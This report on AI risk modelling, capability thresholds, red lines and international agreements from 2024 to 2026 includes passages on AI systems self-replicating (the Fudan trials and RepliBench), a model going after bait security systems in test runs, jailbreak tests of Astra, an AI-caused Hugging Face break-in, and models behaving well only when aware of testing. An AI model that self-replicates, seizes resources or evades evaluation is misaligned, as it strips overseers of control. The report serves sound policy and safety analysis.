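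### Nine attacks, mostly estimated by an AI model

SaferAI extended the method to whole attacks in December 2025, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The paper models nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and expresses the harm in dollars a year. It divides each attack into steps using the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, and represents AI capability using Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards.

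The team compared three levels of capability: no useful AI, the best models of October 2025 (which solved 55 per cent of Cybench and 12.5 per cent of BountyBench), and a hypothetical model that could solve everything in both tests. Newer models have since overtaken those of October 2025.

The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to give 50 sets of estimates for a single scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company, so the experts covered only that one. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five invented specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

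The best models of the time raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. The hypothetical model raised it considerably further. In some scenarios, AI raised the risk mainly by making attacks more likely to succeed, and in others mainly by increasing the number of attackers or the damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor.

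In the two remaining scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated risk fell. The AI estimator's reasoning was that current tools would mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues found that the estimator often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline did. As in the example of the 20 gangs, a narrower range can lower the average even when the best guess stays the same. Part of the apparent fall in risk may therefore come from how the AI model expresses uncertainty.

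On the ransomware scenario, which has both human and AI estimates, the AI estimator's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. Its figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were as much as 70 per cent lower. Together these gaps made the experts' estimates of the increase in total risk much larger than the AI estimator's, in places more than ten times as large. The finding about attempts per attacker is doubtful because attempts are a quantity, and the AI estimator tended to give low figures for quantities.

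The nine experts also differed widely from one another. They disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as they were asked to imagine more capable AI. One gave a value a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their guesses were further from the group's average, as people aware of being outliers arguably should. Some did and others hardly did; the correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another.

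The totals may be too high because the models assume that attackers can get around all of an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not respond. They may also be too low because the models leave out new kinds of attack. All nine scenarios have a human attacker, so none would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and present them as a starting point for criticism.

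### Checking the estimates against events

A flood model can be checked against decades of flood records, but Jackson and colleagues, whose September 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found that AI risk modelling has no comparable check. The catastrophes have not happened, near misses are poorly documented, and even in cybersecurity, damage estimates vary too much between sources for an easy comparison with the past. The paper describes what a test against past events would need but does not carry one out. One of its authors, Malcolm Murray, led the SaferAI studies, so the assessment does not come from opponents of risk modelling.

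Murray, Barrett and colleagues argued that numerical estimates at least make errors in a risk model visible. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and yearly losses stay flat, something in the model is probably wrong. This holds for common attacks, although losses could also stay flat because defences improved or safeguards worked. Anyone checking the risk model would have to measure those effects separately before concluding that the estimate was wrong.

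Until outcomes are available, analysts can test how robust a risk model's conclusions are. They can vary an uncertain input and see whether the conclusion changes, or check whether the most important factors stay in the same order when different experts supply the figures. Jackson and colleagues also suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give different estimates of the total damage but both predict that better password protection would prevent more of it than staff training, and a defender could act on that shared finding. The finding could still be wrong if all the models use the same experts' estimates or leave out the same pathway.

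### The charge of false precision

Critics object that a figure such as "$20 million a year" looks like a measurement but is a series of guesses. The workshop participants shared some of this worry and doubted that the available data justify more detailed models, since extra detail can give a false sense of accuracy. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls risk estimates "still highly unreliable" and warns that companies would have an incentive to produce low ones.

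The objection is strongest for catastrophes without precedent. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that costs $100 billion at one in a thousand, and another puts it at one in 100,000. The expected harm is $100 million a year on the first estimate and $1 million on the second. Ten years without an attack would hardly help to choose between them, because the chance of such a decade is 99 per cent on the first estimate and 99.99 per cent on the second.

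The reply is that a judgement made without numbers still relies on guesses. A company that releases a model because it gives "no significant uplift" is assuming something about how many people will try to misuse it, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. Nobody can challenge those assumptions unless the company states them. Describing the uplift only as "significant" would also have hidden the disagreement in the Cybench workshop, where some experts thought the strongest model would triple the chance of success and others thought it would increase that chance by half.

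This reply justifies writing the numbers down, but it does not make the total reliable. For frequent attacks, analysts can correct the inputs over time, and the estimates may become good enough to guide spending on defence. For unprecedented attacks, the estimates are mainly useful for showing which assumption the result depends on, and coarser figures would better reflect the uncertainty. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), risk standards also allow qualitative and semi-quantitative measures, such as bands that each cover a factor of ten.

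The choice of values also depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues note that any risk model covers only some of the possible scenarios, so its total tends to be a lower bound. Such a total can show that a release is too dangerous, but not that it is safe. To show that a release is safe, a cautious developer would use values from the upper end of the range, which in the Cybench workshop means 75 per cent rather than the average of 58.

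Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk estimates should inform decisions but not determine them. They recommend that companies use the estimates to help choose capability thresholds and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

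## What a red line is, and how it differs from a threshold

A red line rules something out altogether. For example, lorries over 40 tonnes may be banned from a bridge. A threshold is a point beyond which something is allowed only with precautions, as when lorries over 40 tonnes may use a road only with a police escort. People in AI policy often call both red lines, so a developer can seem to have ruled something out when it has only promised to take precautions.

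### Limits on use, behaviour and ability

Some red lines limit what people may use AI for. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses, such as building face-recognition databases by collecting photographs indiscriminately from the internet. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Regulators enforce the ban by checking what companies do, so a capability test would add little. Some of the bans have exceptions, such as one that lets the police use live face recognition in public places for a few purposes, including finding a missing person.

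Other red lines prohibit an AI system from taking certain actions, such as copying itself to another computer without permission. A system that can do this but never does has not crossed the line. Testers therefore have to study what the system tends to do, and someone has to monitor it in use.

The strictest red lines limit what a system may be able to do. For example, Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without human approval and help. A capability test can show whether a system crosses such a line before any harm occurs. But such lines also rule out well-guarded systems and beneficial uses, since a thief and a software owner can use the same skill to find a flaw in the software.

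### Four kinds of threshold

A risk threshold limits expected harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of British nuclear plants, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

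A capability threshold is a level of ability at which stated safeguards or restrictions are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has one for biology and chemistry, called High. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may still release the model, but only with safeguards.

Some developers also set an early-warning line below a capability threshold. Google DeepMind calls this line an alert threshold. In 2025, its model Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the capability threshold.

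Lawmakers also use compute thresholds, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. Koessler and colleagues would use such thresholds only to select models for closer examination, because the amount of computation is a poor guide to harm.

In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The terms, quoted in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), allow thresholds based on capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the conditions of deployment, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed them. Most companies chose capabilities. Raman and colleagues object that capability thresholds leave out gradual damage, such as large-scale discrimination, that does not depend on a model gaining an alarming new capability.

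### Why start from acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues want companies to decide how much risk is acceptable before they set capability thresholds, because harm depends on the number of attackers and the strength of society's defences as well as on what a model can do. A company that picks thresholds because certain skills sound alarming may accept far more risk in cybersecurity than in biology without noticing. It would see the difference if it expressed both risks in expected deaths or dollars. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder for managers to decide that a model's risk is acceptable once the model is finished and customers are waiting.

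The developer sets a risk threshold, models the pathways to harm, and looks for the capability at which the estimated risk would exceed the threshold. In the invented hospital example, one attack a year succeeds and costs $10 million. Suppose the developer will accept at most $5 million of added harm a year, or 1.5 successful attacks instead of one. If its AI model helps only with getting past the hospital's defences, the chance of success at that step can rise from 0.2 to at most 0.3. The capability threshold is the level of skill that would give gangs that chance.

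Choosing the acceptable level is a value judgement, and existing industries offer little guidance. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. The limit also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American rules for rocket launches once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, but later allowed 100 in a million for all three together. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set such limits, and suggest that separate assessors could each estimate only one stage of an attack, to stop companies from steering the estimates towards a convenient total.

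Companies have barely started to define how much risk they would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues rated 12 companies on this, and all of them scored below 25 per cent. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much risk a company's capability thresholds are meant to allow.

### Five frameworks compared

| Framework | What it measures | What crossing a line triggers | Who decides |
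|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High and Critical (2025) | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 (2026) | Help with known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) or with new and far more destructive ones (CB-2) | Stronger protection against misuse and theft, with a public account of the remaining risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
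| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels (2025) | Ability in areas such as weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Alert threshold: a response plan. Capability level: tighter security and a safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, yellow and red lines (2025) | Capability, combined with who might misuse the model and where it runs | Yellow: tighter controls and limited release. Red: suspension until the risk falls | The developer |
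| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Risk tiers that each developer defines, mainly by capability | If the risk is unacceptable: more safeguards, restricted access or no release | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

The Shanghai laboratory's red line comes closest to an actual one, since crossing it means stopping. But work may resume once the developer has reduced the risk, so even this line is conditional. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, calls company thresholds "conditional redlines". Painter is policy director at METR, which helps companies write these policies. He argues that people who disagree about how fast AI will advance can still accept such a commitment, because it imposes no burden unless the dangerous capability appears. In his experience, such commitments also lead companies to hire more security and safety staff,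 since managers see that missing safeguards could delay a new model.

Only the EU code involves an outside authority. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act's duties apply either way. The code lets developers define the tiers. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the top tier for cyberattacks repeats the Preparedness Framework's definition of Critical almost word for word, but the two documents define severe harm differently. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is for regulators, counts more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident as severe harm. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own policy, sets a much higher minimum of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

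The documents also leave the companies a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development, and that it was unclear who had the final say. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but with wording this loose, it is unclear what would count as a violation.

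### The dispute over self-replication

In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI had crossed a red line. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, describes tests of two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. The researchers connected each model to software that let it run commands on a computer and told it to replicate itself. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy of the model was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in half of its trials and Alibaba's in 90 per cent.

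Critics said this was not the capability people feared. The models' files were already on the computer and unprotected, and copying files and starting a program are routine tasks for any administrator. People fear a system that escapes from guarded servers, pays for computers elsewhere and survives attempts to remove it. OpenAI's framework calls a similar capability "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes resisting shutdown and acquiring the resources to keep running. The Fudan trials covered only a small part of this capability.

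The researchers could reply that the scientists in Beijing had drawn the line at copying, and that the models did the copying without technical help. So the result roughly fits the wording of the red line, though it falls well short of the danger the line was meant to prevent.

Britain's AI Security Institute later tested more of the pathway. Its RepliBench, published in April 2025, divides self-replication into obtaining resources, getting the model's files out of protected servers, installing them on new computers and keeping them running there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine in their hardest versions. Models could rent computers and copy files past simple security, but struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. The institute concluded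 that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. In December 2025 it reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tasks were simplified, and success on the separate parts does not show that a model could complete the whole sequence against real defences.

The dispute could have been narrower if the red line had specified what a model must achieve, and against what protection, to cross it. Agreeing on a response would also have helped. In OpenAI's framework, autonomous replication is only a "research category", and the planned response is to start tracking it formally.

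### Whether Astra crossed a red line

Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a broad instruction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, said this level sounded extremely high. It also called the High level vague, and objected that a model must automate attacks to reach High, though it might greatly help human attackers well before then. OpenAI announced its first Critical model less than 17 months after publishing these definitions.

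On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. It then paused only the internal work that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one type of training for its latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. It restarted a large training run on 28 August.

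Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classified the model as Critical. Experts had tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. In the browser, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether success on a few was enough.

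OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers were due to follow within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber capabilities for a small group of testers and acknowledged that this would also delay some legitimate work on fixing security flaws (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

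OpenAI justified releasing Astra by citing tests of its safeguards. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5 per cent of the requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's separate filters and monitoring would have to catch the rest, about one request in 12. Another test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face break-in, with security systems nearby as bait. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the bait in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model can tell it is being tested.

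Critical was therefore a level that required safeguards. OpenAI had never promised not to build or release such a model, and its *Safety overview* (2026) presents Astra as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. In November it released another Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* says the model is meant to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's researchers used it to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. OpenAI would not have designed a product to exceed the Critical level if it had regarded that level as a red line.

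The instruction to "halt further development" was the closest thing to a red line in the framework. But it applied only until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard itself. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, when Astra may have been at that level, OpenAI was still announcing plans to revise it. *Path to Astra* explains what the safeguards have to prevent, but not how well they must work. The safeguards may be good, but outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met a demanding standard or wrote one to fit the protections it already had.

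A conditional line can still lead a developer to hold back a model. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development, and in November it named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it was holding back because meeting its safety standards would take more time.

### Promises that depend on competitors

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace of AI development.

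Painter had described a similar exception a year earlier. Early proposals for these policies let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, but it had to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and tell its staff and the public that the danger was now real. Painter thought the exception needed more detail, such as what would count as calling for intervention.

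OpenAI's framework has a milder exception. If another company releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must announce the change, keep its protection stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Each exception is reasonable for a single company, since its restraint may achieve little if competitors carry on. But Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could weaken across the industry when several companies measure risk relative to one another. If one company lowers its protection, the next can lower its own to just above that level, and each can still comply with its own policy.

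### From a verbal line to a cut score

Examination boards have to choose cut scores when they turn a phrase such as "minimally competent nurse" into a pass mark. They call this standard setting. William Angoff, an American specialist in educational testing, described one of the best-known methods in 1971.

In Angoff's method, a panel of experts imagines a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to pass. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. Each expert's probabilities add up to the score they would expect the candidate to get, and the average of these expected scores across the panel becomes the cut score. In many versions, the experts then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates performed and estimate again.

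In the invented water-utility case, the company took its cut score of 20 out of 40 from the average trainee. An Angoff panel would instead imagine an AI model just capable enough to get an untrained person into the utility's network. Suppose one expert gives this model a 0.9 chance of solving each of 10 easy exercises, 0.5 for each of 20 medium ones and 0.1 for each of 10 hard ones, for a total of 20. A second expert thinks utilities are poorly defended and a weaker model would be enough, so she gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0, for a total of 10. The panel's cut score is the average, 15. The company's model solved 12, which is below the panel's cut score but above the second expert's. Raman and colleagues recommend a safety margin for this kind of uncertainty, which here might mean lowering the cut score to 10.

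In another approach, the bookmark method, experts go through the questions in order of difficulty and mark the point where the borderline candidate would start to fail. SaferAI's workshop on the Cybench hacking exercises was similar, although its purpose was to estimate risk. Suppose a developer wanted to keep the criminal group's chance of completing the malware step below 35 per cent. On Group A's estimates, a model would reach the line by solving the exercise that took the fastest human team 42 minutes, while on Group B's it would have to solve the one that took five and a half hours.

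Standard setting has critics in education too. In 1993, a panel of the American National Academy of Education argued that Angoff's method requires judges to do something nearly impossible, because people are bad at estimating how a hypothetical candidate would do on each question. AI makes the task harder. A person who can solve difficult problems can usually solve easy ones, but an AI model may fail them, so two models with the same score can have very different abilities.

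Examiners can set a pass mark without imagining a candidate. They test people they already know to be competent or incompetent, and choose the score that best separates the two groups. Cybersecurity testers could now try something similar with models that OpenAI has rated High and Critical. But there are still few such models, and their ratings rest partly on test scores.

No major developer has publicly reported using Angoff's method or another established standard-setting procedure. OpenAI does set "indicative thresholds" in advance. These are test scores that suggest a model may have reached a capability threshold. OpenAI does not explain in its framework how it chooses them, and the final classification is a judgement based on all the evidence. For Astra, OpenAI reported a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but did not say what score would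 have meant Critical. It also built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a component of the Chrome browser, because it was concerned that Astra's training data had included material from ExploitBench.

Anthropic has come closer to deriving a cut score from a threat model. When it tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it used factors such as the number of potential attackers to estimate how much help with planning a biological weapon would be too much. It concluded that a fivefold improvement in participants' scores would add significant risk, while an improvement of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable. Participants who used the model scored about 2.5 times as high as those without it. Anthropic did not publish the full calculation, so outsiders could compare this result with the cut score of 2.8 but could not check how Anthropic chose it.

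## Why agreement on red lines is difficult

A company can set its own capability thresholds, but a red line works only if rivals and governments accept it too. Since 2024, scientists, companies and states have signed a series of texts on limits on AI. The scientists proposed specific limits, while governments have mostly promised to test, report and keep talking. The texts that governments have signed do not list any capability that a frontier model must never have.

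### The record from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Beijing, Chinese and Western scientists proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its designers about whether it could do any of these things. The scientists signed as individuals, so the statement did not bind any company or government.

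Two months later, at a summit in Seoul, companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". Twenty companies eventually signed, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also committed to identifying thresholds, but did not name any.

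Campaigners published the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. They asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The organisers give examples, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, but leave the choice of lines to scientists and diplomats.

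On 21 September 2026, 20 states and the European Commission backed a Finnish-Norwegian appeal (full text in President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before deployment and for countries to explore an international institution that could bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". They set no thresholds, and neither the United States nor China was among them. By late November, 32 states backed the appeal, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

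The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. In the Government of the Netherlands' version, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, and to publishing non-sensitive test results in a standard format. Developers also promise to have a way of shutting down models under their control. The text names weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as testing priorities but contains no red line. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders among the signatories (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*).

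The United States and China have held their own talks, and in September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and not to let AI act autonomously in "major military actions" (Reuters, in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, is more general. It refers to the need to keep AI "under human control", without mentioning the military (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

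On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Even if governments meet his deadline, the framework could arrive almost a year after the campaigners' deadline for red lines.

| Text | United States and China | Specific limit | Who would check |
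|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Scientists from both, as individuals | Five red lines | National regulators (proposed) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies from both | None in common; each company sets its own | Mainly the companies |
| Global Call, September 2025 | Individuals from both | Examples only | An independent international body (proposed) |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | Neither government | None | Independent evaluators, perhaps a new institution |
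| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Neither government, but several American companies | None | National authorities and independent evaluators |
| Trump-Xi understanding, November 2026 | Both governments | No autonomous AI in "major" military actions | Not explained |

### Which dangers are real

At the UN General Assembly in 2026, 135 world leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But their concerns differ. *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, Goldberg's interview with Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, describes sharp differences between governments, particularly between richer and poorer countries.

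Countries disagree partly because they differ in which threats they can cope with. Rich countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures that Head Topics attributes to a UN envoy. A government without such a team may worry more about an ordinary cyberattack it cannot stop than about an AI system escaping from a laboratory. At the Barbados summit, participants also asked for computing power, and a member of the UN's scientific panel pointed out that AI models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles.

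Specialists disagree too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2024, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median estimate was 10 per cent when the question was about people failing to control advanced AI systems, and 5 per cent when it was worded more generally. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. The general wording named no cause, so two people who both answered "5 per cent" may have had different dangers in mind.

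Discussion does not necessarily bring estimates of AI risk closer together. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) and 80 experts in various risks. After they had exchanged arguments for months, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

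The institute then brought together 22 people from opposite ends of the debate. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. They expected one of the best they found to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. If both sides expect so little from the next few years of evidence, negotiators cannot count on new test results to settle the disagreement.

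Experts agree much more on what developers should do. In 2023, Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society for *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Of these, 98 per cent agreed that the leading AI companies should test for dangerous capabilities, assess risks before deployment and let third parties audit their models. The researchers had invited 92 people, and those who replied may have been those who cared most about safety. The researchers also did not ask them to agree on which test result should stop a release.

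The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* see signs of convergence in their six workshops in five countries, where the same six topics came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. But people who attend a workshop on red lines are likely to favour having some, and their agreement on topics does not mean they agree on where to set the limits. Even the experts in the Cybench workshop, who all considered the same attack, disagreed widely about how much a strong model would help the criminals.

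States can ban a capability without agreeing on how likely it is to cause a disaster. A government that puts the risk at 1 per cent and one that puts it at 20 per cent might both give up a capability that neither needs. Disagreement about the risk matters most when the capability is also valuable.

### How much risk to accept, and for whose benefit

President Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" rules for AI, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*, The Epoch Times). Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, likewise values the benefits of AI and wants every country to be able to build and use it on its own terms. She also wants her government to be able to switch off the systems it buys.

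Two governments can accept the same estimate of risk and still disagree about a red line. In a hypothetical case, a new model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion a year. The developer's home country gains $20 billion a year from the model and bears $2 billion of the expected harm, so it has good reason to allow the model. A small island state gains $1 million a year and bears $5 million of the expected harm, so it has good reason to want a ban.

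Making developers pay for harm their AI causes abroad could bring countries' interests closer. Mottley said an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*. In the Paris Declaration, policymakers likewise recognise that laws need to make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. Compensation could work for a hacked bank, but no company could pay for a $10 trillion disaster, so countries would still have to agree on how much risk of the worst harms is acceptable.

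### Competition between states and between companies

After meeting Xi, Trump said "Whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. In the same report by Frudd, Bessent argues that the United States must stay ahead of China. If both governments think this way, each may cross a red line that both would like to uphold.

A simple game shows why agreement on red lines is difficult. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to build an AI system beyond a proposed red line. If only one builds, it gains 10 points and its rival loses 10. If both build, the advantages cancel out. But each system also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which each state would lose 100 points, so every system built gives each state an expected loss of 5 points.

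| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State does not build** | 0 | −15 |
| **State builds** | 5 | −10 |

The table gives the state's own result. Building is better by 5 points whatever the rival does, so both states build and end up at −10, although both would be better off at zero. A red line that each could trust the other to respect would solve the problem.

The result depends on the chance of disaster. Above 10 per cent, the expected harm outweighs the advantage, and neither state wants to build even without a treaty. At 0.1 per cent, the states lose only 0.2 points each when both build, so a ban would hardly be worth negotiating. The case for a treaty is therefore strongest between these extremes. Governments that disagree about the chance of disaster may not agree that they have a problem to solve.

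Rivals can still accept limits that put them at little competitive disadvantage. Bessent told CNBC that keeping a human in charge of major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". That is plausible for the decision to start a war, which takes leaders hours or days, but less so for air defence, where waiting a few seconds for a person to decide could mean losing.

Companies sometimes keep a limit despite government pressure. Early in 2026, according to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter asking their own companies to keep the same limits. These limits restrict how customers use a model, and a company would give up far more by agreeing not to build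 a more capable one.

### Words that people can sign but not test

Diplomats often get more signatures by leaving difficult words undefined. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding contains two different rules, one that humans should be involved in "any" military decision that AI makes and another that AI should not act alone in "major" actions. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work in practice.

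The gap matters for weapons already in use. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, AI guides many drones over the last 500 metres to the target, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). A person launches the drone, so a human is involved in the decision at least at the start, and a single drone strike is probably not a "major" action. Both governments could therefore keep using such weapons and claim to be honouring the understanding.

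The Paris Declaration has similar gaps. Developers promise to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that now gives outside testers a few days with a model could argue that this is its existing practice, and so could sign without changing much.

The OECD essay recommends that experts define a red line by describing clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use individual cases to narrow the grey area between them. The Beijing line on power-seeking would need a lot of this narrowing. An AI agent that rents extra computers to finish a task on time has increased its power, but its user may have wanted it to do so. The essay suggests defining power-seeking more precisely as an action that leaves the system with "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Testers would still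 have to decide what counts as substantial. Self-replication is easier to define because a tester can check whether a working copy exists, although the Fudan experiment still led to a dispute over which kind of copying mattered.

Vagueness can also deter countries from signing agreements. In February 2025, Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit because the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address national security, according to ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*.

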